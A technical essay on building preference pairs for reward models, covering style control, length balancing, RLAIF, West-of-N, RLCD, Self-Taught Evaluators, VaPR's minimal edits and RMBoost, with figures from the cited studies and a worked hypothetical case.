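Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. The right correction also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat. Arena made the uncorrected ranking the default for search while it studied the difference. In May 2026, it added terms to correct for two biases in a new kind of vote, collected during ordinary conversations. Users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same organization as the model that wrote the earlier turns.

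Nobody has a good reason to prefer the answer on the left, so removing that bias is uncontroversial. Length is harder, because its coefficient combines votes from people who needed the extra detail with votes from people who were simply impressed by length. It can also include differences in quality that accompany length. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that explains its reasoning, which may make it both longer and better. Style control separates style from everything else that makes a model win, but it can't tell reasonable style preferences from habits. A builder can run the same regression on a reference set to learn how strongly style predicts the labels, but must still decide how much of that relationship to keep.

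### Making style uninformative

A builder who can't tell the habits from the reasonable preferences might remove both. For length, this means selecting pairs so that the longer response wins exactly half the time.

One objection to balancing pairs by length or formatting is that some prompts call for a longer or better formatted answer. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs of instructions for changing a tyre, and the longer response wins in 90 of them because it includes a step that the shorter one omits. To balance these pairs, the builder has to discard 80 of the 90, leaving ten wins for each length. The remaining labels are still correct, but a reward model that can't directly detect a missing step will no longer learn from them to favour the longer instructions, even though those were better in 90 of the original 100 pairs.

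Balancing the dataset as a whole is less drastic because longer answers can still win on instructions and shorter ones on simple factual questions. But an overall figure of 50% can hide unwanted cues within each kind of prompt, as in the earlier example of boxed answers in maths and code.

Singhal and colleagues balanced their three datasets by discarding pairs until, for each size of length difference, the longer response won as often as it lost. The reward models' accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6% on WebGPT, from 70% to 61.9% on Stack and from 80% to 73.1% on RLCD. These drops probably overstate the harm. Balancing left less data to train on, and if the test pairs kept the original bias, a model that ignored length lost an advantage unrelated to quality. The WebGPT result suggests that the original reward model had learned little besides length, since the model trained on balanced pairs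 did barely better than chance.

Balanced data did not reliably produce a neutral reward model either. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT, it fell slightly below zero, to −0.13.

The effects on the trained policies were also mixed. The policy trained with the balanced Stack reward model wrote 148 tokens per answer, compared with 257 for the policy trained with the original, and a panel of simulated judges preferred the shorter answers 57% of the time. The judges preferred the policy trained with the balanced RLCD reward model only 44% of the time. Balancing can evidently help when a reward model has other features to learn from, as seems to have been the case on Stack.

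A more defensible form of neutrality would let style predict the label only to the extent that it improves the answer to that prompt. The fuller tyre instructions could still win, but an answer that just repeated itself would gain nothing from its length. Checking this takes much more work than counting tokens, because someone has to judge quality separately from style.

### Using responses like the policy's

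The easiest way to keep style constant is to introduce an error into a good answer, much as VaPR's targeted edits do. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, object to pairs built by damaging a good answer or by changing the prompt to force a mistake. Such errors differ from natural ones in how they look and when they occur, so the pairs don't represent the responses that a reward model scores during training. A reward model could learn to detect an altered date but still miss an error halfway through a long argument.

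Frick and colleagues' benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, uses natural responses instead. One part contains 16,038 votes by Arena users on answers from 20 models. For the other part, they took prompts with checkable answers, sampled 32 responses to each from a single model, and labelled the responses with tests such as running the code. The correct and incorrect responses in a pair therefore come from the same model, which made the mistakes unprompted.

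Natural responses don't necessarily introduce a length cue. On the checkable pairs, a baseline that judges by verbosity alone was right 46% of the time on average across five subjects. It scored between 48% and 52% on four of them and 31% on coding, where the correct answer was evidently usually the shorter one. A reward model that had learned people's general preference for longer responses would do badly on those coding pairs.

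Frick and colleagues also tested whether their benchmark predicts how well models perform after training. They had nine reward models choose preference pairs from Llama 3.1 8B's own responses, trained a copy of the model on each set with DPO, and collected 12,190 votes from Arena users on the trained models. A reward model's accuracy on the benchmark's human votes was the best predictor of these results, and the benchmark's correlation with them reached 0.77. Among these reward models, RewardBench, an older benchmark that includes adversarial examples and deliberately buggy code, correlated negatively with the results.

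This supports using realistic pairs to *test* reward models. Extending it to *training* data is a reasonable inference, but the experiment didn't vary the reward models' training data, and it covered only nine reward models and one base model. Arena votes were also both the predictor and the outcome, so a shared preference for certain styles may have raised the correlation. With style-controlled outcomes, the correlations for the human votes fell slightly, while those for the checkable pairs stayed the same.

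Realistic responses still need reliable labels, and two answers from the same policy can be hard to tell apart. On the checkable pairs, where guessing would score 50%, the best reward model chose the correct answer 69% of the time and the best language-model judge 68%. Current judges would probably do better on the same pairs than these 2024 systems, but current policies may also make subtler mistakes. A judge that tends to pick the longer answer when unsure will also create a length cue that the responses didn't have.

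Automatic checks avoid this problem only when the answer can be checked and the policy sometimes gets it right and sometimes wrong. Frick and colleagues generally discarded prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of responses were correct. Pairs sampled from a policy also go out of date as training changes how the policy writes.

### Preferred answers need not look human

"Matching human style" could also mean making the responses read as though people had written them. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people prefer such answers. In the study, 100 annotators compared AI answers with real answers to the same questions from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. For each of 134 pairs, they said which answer seemed more human-written and which they would rather like or endorse. They judged the direct AI answer less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred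 it in 60.4% (95% confidence interval: 52.0% to 68.3%).

Making the answers more human-like had no clear effect on preference. When the model saw a real answer as an example, its answers seemed more human than the real ones in 25.4% of comparisons, up from 6.7%. The annotators preferred the model's answers in 63.4% of comparisons, well within the earlier interval.

The annotators answered both questions in the same interface, so deciding which answer a person had written may have influenced which one they preferred. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Their benchmark also includes unpopular human answers, so the 60.4% isn't a win rate against the best human writing. Still, the gap between the two judgments is wide enough to treat resemblance to human writing and human preference as different goals. A reward model needs to predict preference, so a builder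 who removes every trace of machine style may be pursuing the wrong goal.

The study also suggests that when builders ask a model to write a better and a worse answer, the two may not differ in the way that popular and unpopular human answers do. The researchers collected 1.17 million human answers and ranked those to each question by votes. They then asked language models to write answers aimed at four levels of popularity. When asked for more popular answers, the models added more claims, evidence and explicit reasoning, but the popular human answers stood out more for emotional appeal and memorable expression.

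A predictor trained on the AI answers achieved a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and intended levels on other AI answers. On real answers the correlation was −0.07, no better than guessing. A reward model trained on pairs made this way could score very well on its own data and still fail to predict which answers people vote for.

Votes on a website are also an imperfect measure of preference, since they depend partly on who sees an answer and when. The annotators liked the AI answers even though those answers lacked the features associated with votes. "Human preference" can therefore mean different things depending on how people express it, and a builder has to choose the kind of judgment that fits the reward model's intended use.

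### A case: short answers from 2023 and a policy that writes long ones

Suppose a builder has QA Feedback, a 2023 dataset whose answers average 108 tokens. The builder's current policy, invented for this example, writes answers that average 600 tokens and use headings and lists.

The builder should start from the kinds of responses the reward model will have to score. QA Feedback contains no formatted 600-token answers, so a reward model trained on synthetic pairs that matched its lengths would have to extrapolate to score such answers. Most pairs should therefore consist of two responses from the current policy to the kinds of prompt it will receive. Some should also include shorter and plainer answers, because training may push the policy toward them and the reward model would then have to score them.

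For a product that needs short answers, such as a voice assistant, the builder would instead teach the policy to write briefly before sampling pairs from it. Copying QA Feedback's style makes sense only if the prompts, typical responses and intended use are all still much the same.

The builder must next decide what to keep from the old labels. The QA Feedback workers chose the answer with fewer or less serious errors, and that standard applies equally well to long answers. The length ratio doesn't carry over as well, because how often workers chose the longer of two brief answers from one small model is weak evidence of whether people want 600 tokens or 300. The builder can keep the standard and stop trying to match the old pairs' style, but still use those pairs to test whether the reward model detects factual errors in short answers.

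To decide how style should relate to the labels, the builder needs some new human judgments on the policy's own responses. Suppose people label 200 pairs of how-to answers and 200 pairs of answers to simple factual questions. They prefer the longer answer in 62% of the how-to pairs and 41% of the factual ones, each with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The overall rate, 51.5%, looks neutral only because the opposite preferences on the two kinds of prompt nearly cancel out. The builder should set a separate target for each kind.

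The longer answer won 124 of the 200 how-to pairs, or 62%, but the target doesn't have to match that full rate. The builder can have reviewers look for the reason the longer answer won each pair. Suppose they find that in 14 of these pairs the longer answer added nothing useful and was otherwise no better. Counting those as ties gives 110 wins and 14 half-wins, or 58.5%. This figure is only an estimate because reviewers have biases of their own. Comparisons that vary only style would give a cleaner one. The reviewers should also examine pairs that the shorter answer won, in case people chose it only because it was easier to read.

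Once the targets are set, the builder can label the synthetic pairs. For prompts like those in QA Feedback, a judge can check each claim against the passages supplied with the question. For other prompts, people should recheck a sample of the judge's decisions, especially those favoring the longer or more heavily formatted answer. If the judge prefers the longer answer in 75% of the how-to pairs and the target is 58.5%, the builder should find out whether the judge is rewarding length before discarding pairs to match the target. If the judge is unreliable, a few thousand human labels on the policy's own responses may be more useful than a much larger synthetic set.

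## Ways of generating pairs and the style each leaves behind

Each common procedure for generating preference pairs tends to create its own style difference between the chosen and rejected responses.

| Method | Where the two responses come from | What fixes the label |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | Two samples from a policy | The verdict of a language model that reads both |
| West-of-N | The best and worst of N samples from a policy | The scores of an existing preference model |
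| RLCD | One model under a favourable and an unfavourable prompt | Which prompt the model received |
| Self-Taught Evaluators | One model's answers to an instruction and to an altered version of it | Which instruction the answer was for |
| Editing | A good response and a damaged copy | Which response is the copy |

RLAIF and West-of-N collect responses first and label them afterwards, so chosen and rejected responses can differ in style only if the labeller's choices depend on style or on something correlated with it. Contrasting prompts, altered instructions and edits fix the label before anyone reads the responses, so the style difference comes from how the model writes under each instruction. When a strong model's response always counts as better than a weak one's, the difference similarly comes from the two models' writing habits.

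### Labelling two samples with a model

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human labeller with a language model. A policy generates two responses to a prompt, and the labelling model compares them using instructions about what makes a response better. Its judgment becomes the preference label.

Before the verdict the two responses are interchangeable, because the same policy wrote both in the same way. This limits how strong a formatting cue the judge can create. Suppose the policy uses bullet points in a share p of its responses. Exactly one of two independent samples then has them with probability 2p(1 − p). If the judge picks the response with bullet points in a share q of those cases, the gap between chosen and rejected responses is

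p_c − p_r = 2p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the gap is 0.10, and by the formula of Curci and colleagues, bullet points alone predict 55% of the labels. A judge that always picked the bulleted response would raise this to only 75%, since half the pairs don't differ in bullet points. If the policy uses bullet points in only 2% of its responses, a judge that always prefers them creates a gap of just 0.04. The gap has no such ceiling when two different models write the two responses. A judge's bias about length can affect more pairs, because two samples almost always differ in length by at least a little.

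RLAIF also permits an unusually clean comparison with human labels. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) used RLAIF as a baseline and had PaLM 2, a Google model, relabel response pairs from existing human-labelled datasets. Both sets contain the same responses, so any mismatch must come from the labels. Pace and colleagues did not report how often PaLM 2 chose the longer response, which would have shown how far its labels changed the length ratio. Reward models trained on those labels performed well when GPT-4 judged the results. Pace and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias in this evaluation, which could arise because the two language models may choose responses in a similar style.

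### Keeping the best and worst of many samples

Two samples from one policy are often about equally good, so a judge will mislabel many such pairs. West-of-N, short for "best-of-N plus worst-of-N", avoids these pairs by sampling more responses and keeping only the best and worst.

Pace and colleagues first trained a base preference model on half of a human-labelled dataset. For each prompt in the other half, the policy wrote 64 responses and the base model compared them in a knockout tournament. The overall winner and loser became the chosen and rejected responses. The researchers then trained a new reward model on equal parts human-labelled and West-of-N pairs. The table gives their results on TL;DR. The win rate is how often the reward model's pick from 64 responses beat a single response from the policy, according to a separate preference model.

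| Training data | Accuracy on human labels | Win rate of selected response |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human-labelled pairs | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus two samples labelled by the base model | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus best against a random sample | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus best against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Pace and colleagues also prove that if the base model's predicted probabilities are always within ε of the true ones, then as N grows the West-of-N label is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε. For ε = 0.1, that is 80%. The proof assumes that the policy can produce some pair on which the true preference is certain, and that the error bound holds for every pair. A search through 64 responses selects the pair on which the base model is most confident, and the model will misjudge some of these pairs because of their style.

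When scores correlate with length, sampling more responses per prompt makes the best-scoring response more likely to be longer than the worst. Suppose that among responses to one prompt, the base model's scores and the lengths are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3. With two samples, the scores are about 1.1 standard deviations apart on average, and the higher-scoring response is longer about 60% of the time. With 64 samples, the best and worst scores are about 4.7 standard deviations apart on average, and the best response is longer than the worst about 85% of the time. With a correlation of 0.55, the lowest that Singhal and colleagues found in their three reward models, those percentages would be 69% and 98%.

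A larger N makes the labels more accurate and also strengthens the length cue. The stronger cue is harmless to the extent that longer responses score higher because their content is better. But if the base model gives any extra score for length alone, that bias will be larger in the pairs than in the human labels the base model learned from.

Pace and colleagues did not measure length or formatting, so the size of this effect in their data is unknown. They found that label quality rose with N and saw no sign that a larger N had begun to exploit errors in the base model. But GPT-4 judged label quality, and if it shared the base model's bias toward longer responses, it would have judged the same pairs to be correctly labeled.

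West-of-N pairs are closer to the policy's own writing. Extreme samples are less typical of the policy than average ones, but even with N = 64 they were orders of magnitude more likely under the policy than the responses in the human-labelled pairs. Discarding the least likely pairs further improved the reward model's ability to select good responses.

### Asking for a good and a bad response

RLCD, or reinforcement learning from contrast distillation, gives a model two versions of a prompt, one asking for a good response and one for a bad response. The prompt determines each response's label, so the method doesn't need a judge.

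For TL;DR, Pace and colleagues asked for a summary of at most 130 characters and inserted into the prompt an adjective from one of ten opposed pairs, such as "accurate" and "inaccurate" or "clear" and "confusing". PaLM 2 wrote both summaries in each pair, because the much weaker policy could not reliably follow the adjective. The reward model is therefore trained only on PaLM 2's summaries but later has to score another model's.

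A builder can control part of the style difference within a pair by choosing the adjectives. An "inaccurate" summary of the post about flea treatments can be as long and fluent as an "accurate" one. An "incomplete" summary has to leave something out, so it will usually be shorter than a "comprehensive" one, although the character limit reduces the difference. An "incoherent" summary may contain broken sentences that no current policy would write. "Accurate" against "inaccurate" therefore looks safer than "comprehensive" against "incomplete".

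These are expectations. In a different RLCD dataset, studied by Singhal and colleagues, chosen responses did tend to be longer than rejected ones, though less consistently than in the Qwen pairs of Curci and colleagues. The rejected responses may also show other signs of being deliberately bad, judging by the answers written to order in the study by Zhang, Xiang and colleagues.

Pace and colleagues found that adding RLCD pairs to human-labelled data helped less than adding West-of-N pairs. They attribute the difference to noisy labels and text unlike the policy's own. Their experiment changed both at once, along with the model that wrote the responses, so it can't separate the two explanations.

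### Answering a slightly different question

A model asked to write badly may do so in an artificial way. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) instead got their rejected responses from a model asked to write well. The model first answers an instruction as usual, and this answer becomes the chosen response. Given the instruction and its answer, the model then writes a closely related instruction with a different meaning, and a good answer to that one. This new answer should be a worse response to the original instruction, so it becomes the rejected response.

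For example, the original instruction might ask how to change a car tyre and the altered one how to check its pressure. The model will probably use the same tone and a numbered list for both, so the answers differ mainly in content: only one addresses the original question. Length can still differ, because checking the pressure takes fewer steps. Nothing in the procedure makes the altered question consistently easier or harder, but if a model habitually simplified the instruction, the chosen responses would tend to be longer. The chosen response is also in the model's context when it writes the rejected one, so it may copy the layout or shorten what it has already explained.

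Wang and colleagues applied this method to 20,582 reasoning instructions from real users and trained Llama 3 70B as a judge that explains its verdict before giving it. Over five rounds, the judge's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. The same procedure with human labels from another dataset reached 87.0%. In a separate test on the same instructions, accuracy was 80.7% when they asked the model directly for a bad answer and 83.8% when they altered the instruction. This fits the idea that deliberately bad answers are too easy to recognize, but Wang and colleagues did not compare the style of the two sets, and the altered instructions may also have produced more instructive mistakes.

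The method's weakness is that the altered instruction may not change the right answer. In Wang and colleagues' example, a user asks for the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000. Both responses arrive at 35% by the same calculation and differ in little except that one uses "percentage difference" where the other uses "percentage increase" or "percentage calculation". The judge rates both correct, then prefers the one with the more specific term. Because the responses don't differ in quality, training on this label teaches a preference about wording.

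Their filter doesn't reliably catch such cases. For each pair, they sampled 15 judgments from the current model, kept one that agreed with the label, and discarded the pair only if none did. A judge that chose at random would agree at least once in 15 tries more than 99.99% of the time. Even if the judge agreed with the label only 20% of the time, the filter would keep the pair 96% of the time. Requiring a majority of the judgments to agree would remove more of the doubtful labels, but also some of the hardest valid pairs.

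### Editing a good response into a bad one

Altering the instruction still produces an entirely new text. Editing keeps most of the original text and changes only the part that makes it right, so the builder has the most direct control over length and wording. Editing is also more restrictive than Shen and colleagues' RMBoost method, in which a model writes a second response after seeing the first.

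*VaPR*, from October 2025, develops the idea for models that answer questions about images. The researchers started with LLaVA-665K, a large collection of image instructions with good answers. They removed tasks that leave little room for a subtle error, such as multiple-choice questions, requests for coordinates and questions about text within an image. They kept yes/no questions but expanded the answers into sentences. About 270,000 examples remained.

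Next, they sorted the instructions into ten categories by keyword. For instance, "many" indicates a counting task and "where" a spatial one. They drew a sample from each category and balanced the yes/no questions so that half the correct answers were "yes".

In the last stage, GPT-4o edited the good answers. It received the instruction, the answer and a prompt for the category, but not the image. Under the counting prompt, GPT-4o had to change every count in the answer, keep the counts realistic, and edit the rest only where grammar or fluency required it. General prompts had often led to irrelevant changes, extra words or a different style. For captions, GPT-4o first listed the details in the text, such as the colour of an aircraft or the position of a truck, and then changed a random 50% to 75% of them. This produced about 30,000 pairs for about $300.

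*VaPR* uses a question about how many planes are visible in an image to compare its own rejected response with two that have the faults its method is meant to avoid. The last two columns show the number of words in each sentence and how many words one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the chosen response into that sentence.

| Response | Text | Words | Word edits |
|---|---|---|---|
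| Chosen | There are four planes visible in the image. | 8 | – |
| Rejected, VaPR | There are six planes visible in the image. | 8 | 1 |
| Rejected, different style | Five planes can be seen in the image. | 8 | 5 |
| Rejected, different length | Says there are seven planes and adds that each leaves a white trail | 18 | 11 |

Minimal edits cause a problem if the editor keeps reusing the same substitutes. If GPT-4o usually changed a count to "six", a model could learn that answers with "six" are wrong. The researchers therefore kept a penalty list of GPT-4o's most frequent replacements, updated it after every ten edits and barred GPT-4o from using anything on it. When an edit broke this rule, the script retried once and, if that failed, returned the example to the pool for a later run. The colour and counting prompts both worked this way, and the researchers used a similar list to vary the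 kinds of detail changed in captions.

Three annotators, including some of the researchers, checked 500 pairs and found that 97% met the criteria for a good rejected response. They were told to ignore length and similarity of wording, so this result supports the labels but is not evidence about style.

### How close the pairs are

*VaPR* measures the style of its pairs and compares them with four earlier datasets for image models. HA-DPO and POVID used a large commercial model to create or annotate responses, while RLAIF-V and CSR used responses and feedback from the model in training. Edit distance is the number of word edits between the chosen and rejected response. The token gap is the average absolute difference in their lengths. Long responses have more than 100 tokens.

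| | VaPR | HA-DPO | POVID | RLAIF-V | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance, all pairs | 6 | 49 | 30 | 62 | 97 |
| Edit distance, short responses | 3 | 24 | 16 | 17 | – |
| Edit distance, long responses | 19 | 65 | 53 | 76 | 97 |
| Token gap, all pairs | 3 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 27 |
| Token gap, long responses | 8 | 20 | 27 | 18 | 27 |
| Rejected response longer | 79% | 59% | 76% | 55% | 62% |

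The overall distances exaggerate VaPR's advantage. Longer texts allow more edits, and CSR contains only long responses. More than four-fifths of VaPR's are short. Among long responses, CSR's distance is about five times VaPR's, compared with sixteen times overall. VaPR still has the closest pairs among both short and long responses.

Edit distance measures how much wording two responses share, which only partly reflects their style. A caption with twenty false details can keep the original's tone and layout and still be twenty edits away. Adding "Certainly!" to the start of every rejected response would add only one edit per pair, but a model could identify every rejected response from that word alone. A low edit distance rules out wholesale rewriting but not a small difference that recurs in every pair.

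In the last row of the table, the chosen response is longer in 21% of VaPR's pairs and the rejected response is longer in 79%. These shares add up to 100%, which leaves no room for ties, but VaPR must contain many ties because edits such as swapping "four" for "six" leave the length unchanged. *VaPR* does not explain how it counted them. If the rejected response really is longer in 79% of pairs, a model can get 79% of the labels right by preferring the shorter response, which is nearly as strong a cue as in the Qwen pairs of Curci and colleagues.

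The 79% may include many pairs of equal length, because the average gap in that group is only 1 token, compared with 10 tokens when the chosen response is longer. If half of all pairs were equal in length and the rejected response were strictly longer in 29%, preferring the shorter response and guessing at random on ties would be right only 54% of the time. The published figures are compatible with either a strong length cue or almost none, so anyone who trains on the dataset should recount the pairs.

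The average length difference is also in the opposite direction from the shares. Weighted by how often each case occurs, it makes the chosen response about 1.3 tokens longer. A reward model could learn both that a response one word shorter is slightly more or less likely to be rejected, depending on the ties, and that a response ten tokens shorter is usually the rejected one.

The data that *VaPR* calls ground truth contains good answers but no human choices between two responses. When people compare two samples from a model, as in QA Feedback, the texts usually differ in many words. Two responses that differ in one word are probably much more similar than the two in a human-labelled pair, so VaPR gives up some similarity to a human-labelled reference set to make the responses within each pair similar.

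### What the training results can show

The researchers trained six models from three families on the 30,000 pairs with DPO and tested them on ten benchmarks. The average relative improvement across the benchmarks was 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. In absolute terms, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model gained about 2.3 points on average, and the Qwen2.5-VL model of the same size gained about 0.6. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone made most scores worse, so the benefit came from the contrast within each pair.

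For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model, about two-thirds of the average relative gain came from the three benchmarks that GPT-4 scores, where GPT-4's preference for a certain style might have contributed. The model also improved on tests with fixed answers. On one that pairs similar images with questions whose answers differ, its score rose from 12.7 to 14.5, which a style preference would not easily explain.

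To connect its gains with style, *VaPR* compares its pairs with those from POVID and SIMA, a method in which a model writes two responses and judges them itself. After the same number of training steps, VaPR's models scored 4 to 5% higher than POVID's in the LLaVA family and 2 to 3% higher in the Qwen2-VL family. Reward accuracy quickly reached 1 during training on POVID, meaning the policy ranked every training pair correctly, but rose gradually and stayed below 1 on VaPR. The researchers think the POVID policy was exploiting differences in length and style.

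This suspicion is reasonable, and it fits the fact that, before any training, the reference model assigned lower probability to POVID's rejected responses than to VaPR's, but about the same probability to the chosen responses. But POVID's errors may be more obvious, which would raise reward accuracy in the same way. The two datasets also have different prompts. A better test would keep VaPR's prompts and false details and rewrite only the style of the rejected responses, as in the planes example. The researchers had the means to build such a dataset but don't report training on one.

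SIMA's results show that similar responses make a useful pair only if they still differ in the quality the model is meant to learn. When SIMA was run on 10,000 of VaPR's prompts, about 20% of the resulting pairs were exact duplicates. Reward accuracy stayed around 50%, and the trained models often did worse than before.

An open model can also do the editing. When Qwen3-32B replaced GPT-4o, the average edit distance rose to 10 and the token gap to 6, and the trained models performed 99% as well. The researchers left out captions and abstract reasoning, however, because Qwen3-32B often changed one detail without updating others that depended on it. For example, it might move a scene to another room but leave the bathtub in it, whereas GPT-4o would change the bathtub to an oven.

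### Learning to recognize an edit

That stray bathtub would let a reward model identify the edited response without any information about the image. In most VaPR pairs, the chosen response is an original and the rejected response is an edit, so any consistent effect of editing will predict the label. A reward model trained on deliberately inserted errors may learn to separate edited text from original text and do well on its own data without learning to detect errors in general.

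In some of VaPR's published examples, a person could guess which description is false without seeing the picture. In one, a predominantly white living room becomes predominantly turquoise, with turquoise furniture and turquoise elements on a brick wall. In another, an orange, blue and silver train becomes pink, turquoise and white. The penalty list may add to the problem, because barring the most common substitutes pushes the editor towards rarer and less plausible ones. *VaPR* doesn't report how often a model could pick the chosen response from the text alone, which would measure how much of the label depends on plausibility.

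Such a cue matters because a policy's own mistakes look different. When a policy miscounts the planes, it writes a number to which it gave a high probability, so the error fits the rest of the sentence and may be its most plausible word. A reward model that has learned to penalize implausible words will miss these errors, which are the most important ones to catch, and may mark down a true but surprising answer. Frick and colleagues object to damaged answers on similar grounds, but how much harm the cue does in practice remains an open question.

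The easiest precaution is to ask the editing model to be subtle. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) includes a prompt for building reward-model test data that instructs a model to rewrite a response so that it fails in a specified way but still looks like natural output. The model then grades its rewrite against each item on a checklist, with half marks allowed. Partly correct responses can therefore stay in the data, which makes the failures less uniform. The instruction to look natural may help, but the grading covers only the checklist, so nothing verifies that the rewrite looks natural.

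*SeaPO* (2025), by contrast, prompts the model to "clearly incorporate" a named type of error, with no request to preserve length or style. It then uses a second prompt to check whether the error is present. This protects the label, since an edit that changed nothing important would fail the check. But if a builder keeps only the responses that pass, the data loses the errors that the checker overlooks, which are likely to include the subtlest ones.

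Editing both responses deals with the cue more directly. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) does this to test whether reward models can detect one error in a response of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. It inserts a false or harmful statement into the rejected response and a harmless one at the same position in the chosen response, so a reward model can't identify the rejected response just by detecting an insertion. The harmless statement still has to resemble the harmful one in length and tone, or those differences become a new cue. The benchmark excludes reasoning tasks because an inserted error would disrupt the logical flow, a limitation that also applies to training data.

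VaPR already does something similar for yes/no questions, where the prompt has GPT-4o paraphrase the correct answer as well as write the false one. A builder could extend this to the other categories by having the same editor reword one detail of the chosen response without making it false. The planes pair might then read "There are four aircraft visible in the image" and "There are six planes visible in the image", and the editor would have changed one word in each. The edit distance would rise from 1 to 2, but the pair would contain fewer clues to its origin.

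Matching the kinds of error that a policy makes is harder, and may not be enough. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) tested injected errors in multiplication. The researchers took 100 of a fine-tuned model's own faulty solutions, cut each off just before the first mistake, and drew 10,000 artificial errors for that step. Nearly all the model's real mistakes appeared among them, often with high probability, yet training on such errors failed to teach models to correct themselves. Self-correction is a different task from ranking two responses, so the result is only indirect evidence about reward models. It suggests that a model trained on artificial errors may not recognize natural ones, even when the artificial errors cover them well. Where answers are checkable, builders can avoid this risk by using pairs that contain the policy's own mistakes,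 and can add edited pairs for errors that the policy makes too rarely to sample.

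## Writing the second response from the first: the RMBoost method and its evidence

VaPR's minimal edits make the two responses in a pair more alike than two ordinary responses, and the rejected response is always the edited one. RMBoost relaxes both restrictions. A model writes the second response after reading the first, but it can change any amount of the text, and for some pairs it must write a better response instead of a worse one. Shen and colleagues first published the method under the title *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation*.

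The study's models are now several generations old. PaLM 2-L, the largest of Google's PaLM 2 models from 2023, generated most of the data, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated data for a further test. The reward models were PaLM 2-XXS, Gemma 2B, and Gemini-Nano-1 and Gemini-Nano-2, which Google designed to run on phones. Current models should be better at rewriting a response as instructed, but also better at judging responses, so RMBoost's advantage over data labelled by a judge may be smaller today.

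### How the method makes a pair

RMBoost starts from unlabeled prompts. Shen and colleagues' example for TL;DR is a Reddit post by someone whose parents' car broke down. The parents had called AAA, a roadside-assistance club, but a police officer made them use an unknown towing company immediately. The driver charged $115, said the distance was over six miles, though the poster measured about four, and refused to unload the car until they paid in cash. The poster asks whether this is as sketchy as it sounds and what the family can do.

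PaLM 2-L is first given the post and a description of three aspects of a good summary (coherence, accuracy and coverage), and writes a good summary. The procedure then fixes the label, and in this example the second summary must be the worse one. PaLM 2-L is given the post, the same three aspects and the first summary, and is instructed to pick a few of the aspects and write another summary that is worse on those. The first summary becomes the chosen response and the second the rejected one, without any judge comparing them.

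The first summary has 86 words. The second has 69, because it leaves out the call to AAA and the officer's order to move the car immediately. From the towing charge onwards, the two are almost identical. Shen and colleagues describe the second summary as worse in both coverage and accuracy, but everything it states agrees with the post, so only its coverage is visibly worse. Even the better summary omits the poster's question and the fact that the poster measured only about four miles.

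The length ratio of this pair is 1.25, and other pairs are likely to differ in length for the same reason. Making coverage worse removes text and improving it adds text, so the better response tends to be longer whichever one the model writes second. Generating half the pairs in each direction doesn't remove this length cue, but it could keep traces of rewriting from becoming a cue, since the rewritten response would be chosen half the time and rejected half the time.

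Both summaries are also far longer than the 24 to 48 tokens allowed for the Reddit authors' summaries in TL;DR, and RMBoost's prompts for this dataset set no length limit.

To get pairs in which the second response is better, Shen and colleagues reverse the order of the two prompts and change a few words. This suggests that the model first writes a deliberately poor response and then improves on it. If so, the rejected responses in these pairs may have the same artificial faults as RLCD's bad responses.

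An optional last step uses a language model to compare the two finished responses, as in RLAIF, and discards low-quality pairs. In Shen and colleagues' data, this step removed about 25% of RMBoost's pairs but under 5% of RLCD's. If the removals were correct, about a quarter of RMBoost's pairs had wrong labels or responses that barely differed in quality, which weakens the claim that fixing the label in advance avoids errors. If the removals were mistaken, the step discarded valid pairs, probably the subtler ones, and kept those with more obvious contrasts.

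### The case in terms of β

Shen and colleagues support the method by deriving β, the re-weighting factor that compares an example's probability under the synthetic and the human-labelled data. Training on synthetic data is equivalent to training on human-labelled data with each example's loss multiplied by its β, so the two objectives are the same if every β is 1.

Write x for the prompt, a and b for the first and second responses, and ℓ for the label. Shen and colleagues assume that human-labelled data come from sampling two responses independently and asking a person to choose:

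P_human(x, a, b, ℓ) = P(x) · P(a | x) · P(b | x) · P_human(ℓ | x, a, b).

RLAIF samples its responses in the same way and changes only the labeller, so the first three factors cancel:

β_RLAIF = P_judge(ℓ | x, a, b) / P_human(ℓ | x, a, b).

In the simplest version of their noise model, the judge reverses the human label with a fixed probability e. If people would give the recorded label with probability p, then

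β_RLAIF = (1 − e) + e(1 − p)/p.

Suppose that 95% of people prefer a and that e is 0.1. An example labeled with a as the winner has a β of 0.91, and one labeled with b as the winner has a β of 2.8. If 99% of people prefer a, the β of the wrong label rises to 10.8. Shen and colleagues' main objection to RLAIF is that a wrong label gets far too much weight when people clearly agree.

RLCD avoids the judge, but its contrasting prompts alter the distributions of both responses. When a is the good response,

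β_RLCD = [P(a | x, good prompt) / P(a | x)] · [P(b | x, bad prompt) / P(b | x)] · [P(ℓ) / P_human(ℓ | x, a, b)].

For RMBoost, Shen and colleagues treat the first response as an ordinary sample, so its probability cancels and only the second response's distribution changes:

β_RMBoost = [P(b | x, a, ℓ, instruction) / P(b | x)] · [P(ℓ) / P_human(ℓ | x, a, b)].

The RMBoost paper argues that its method causes some shift in the second response but produces fewer label errors, and that this trade-off benefits reward-model training if the shift is small enough.

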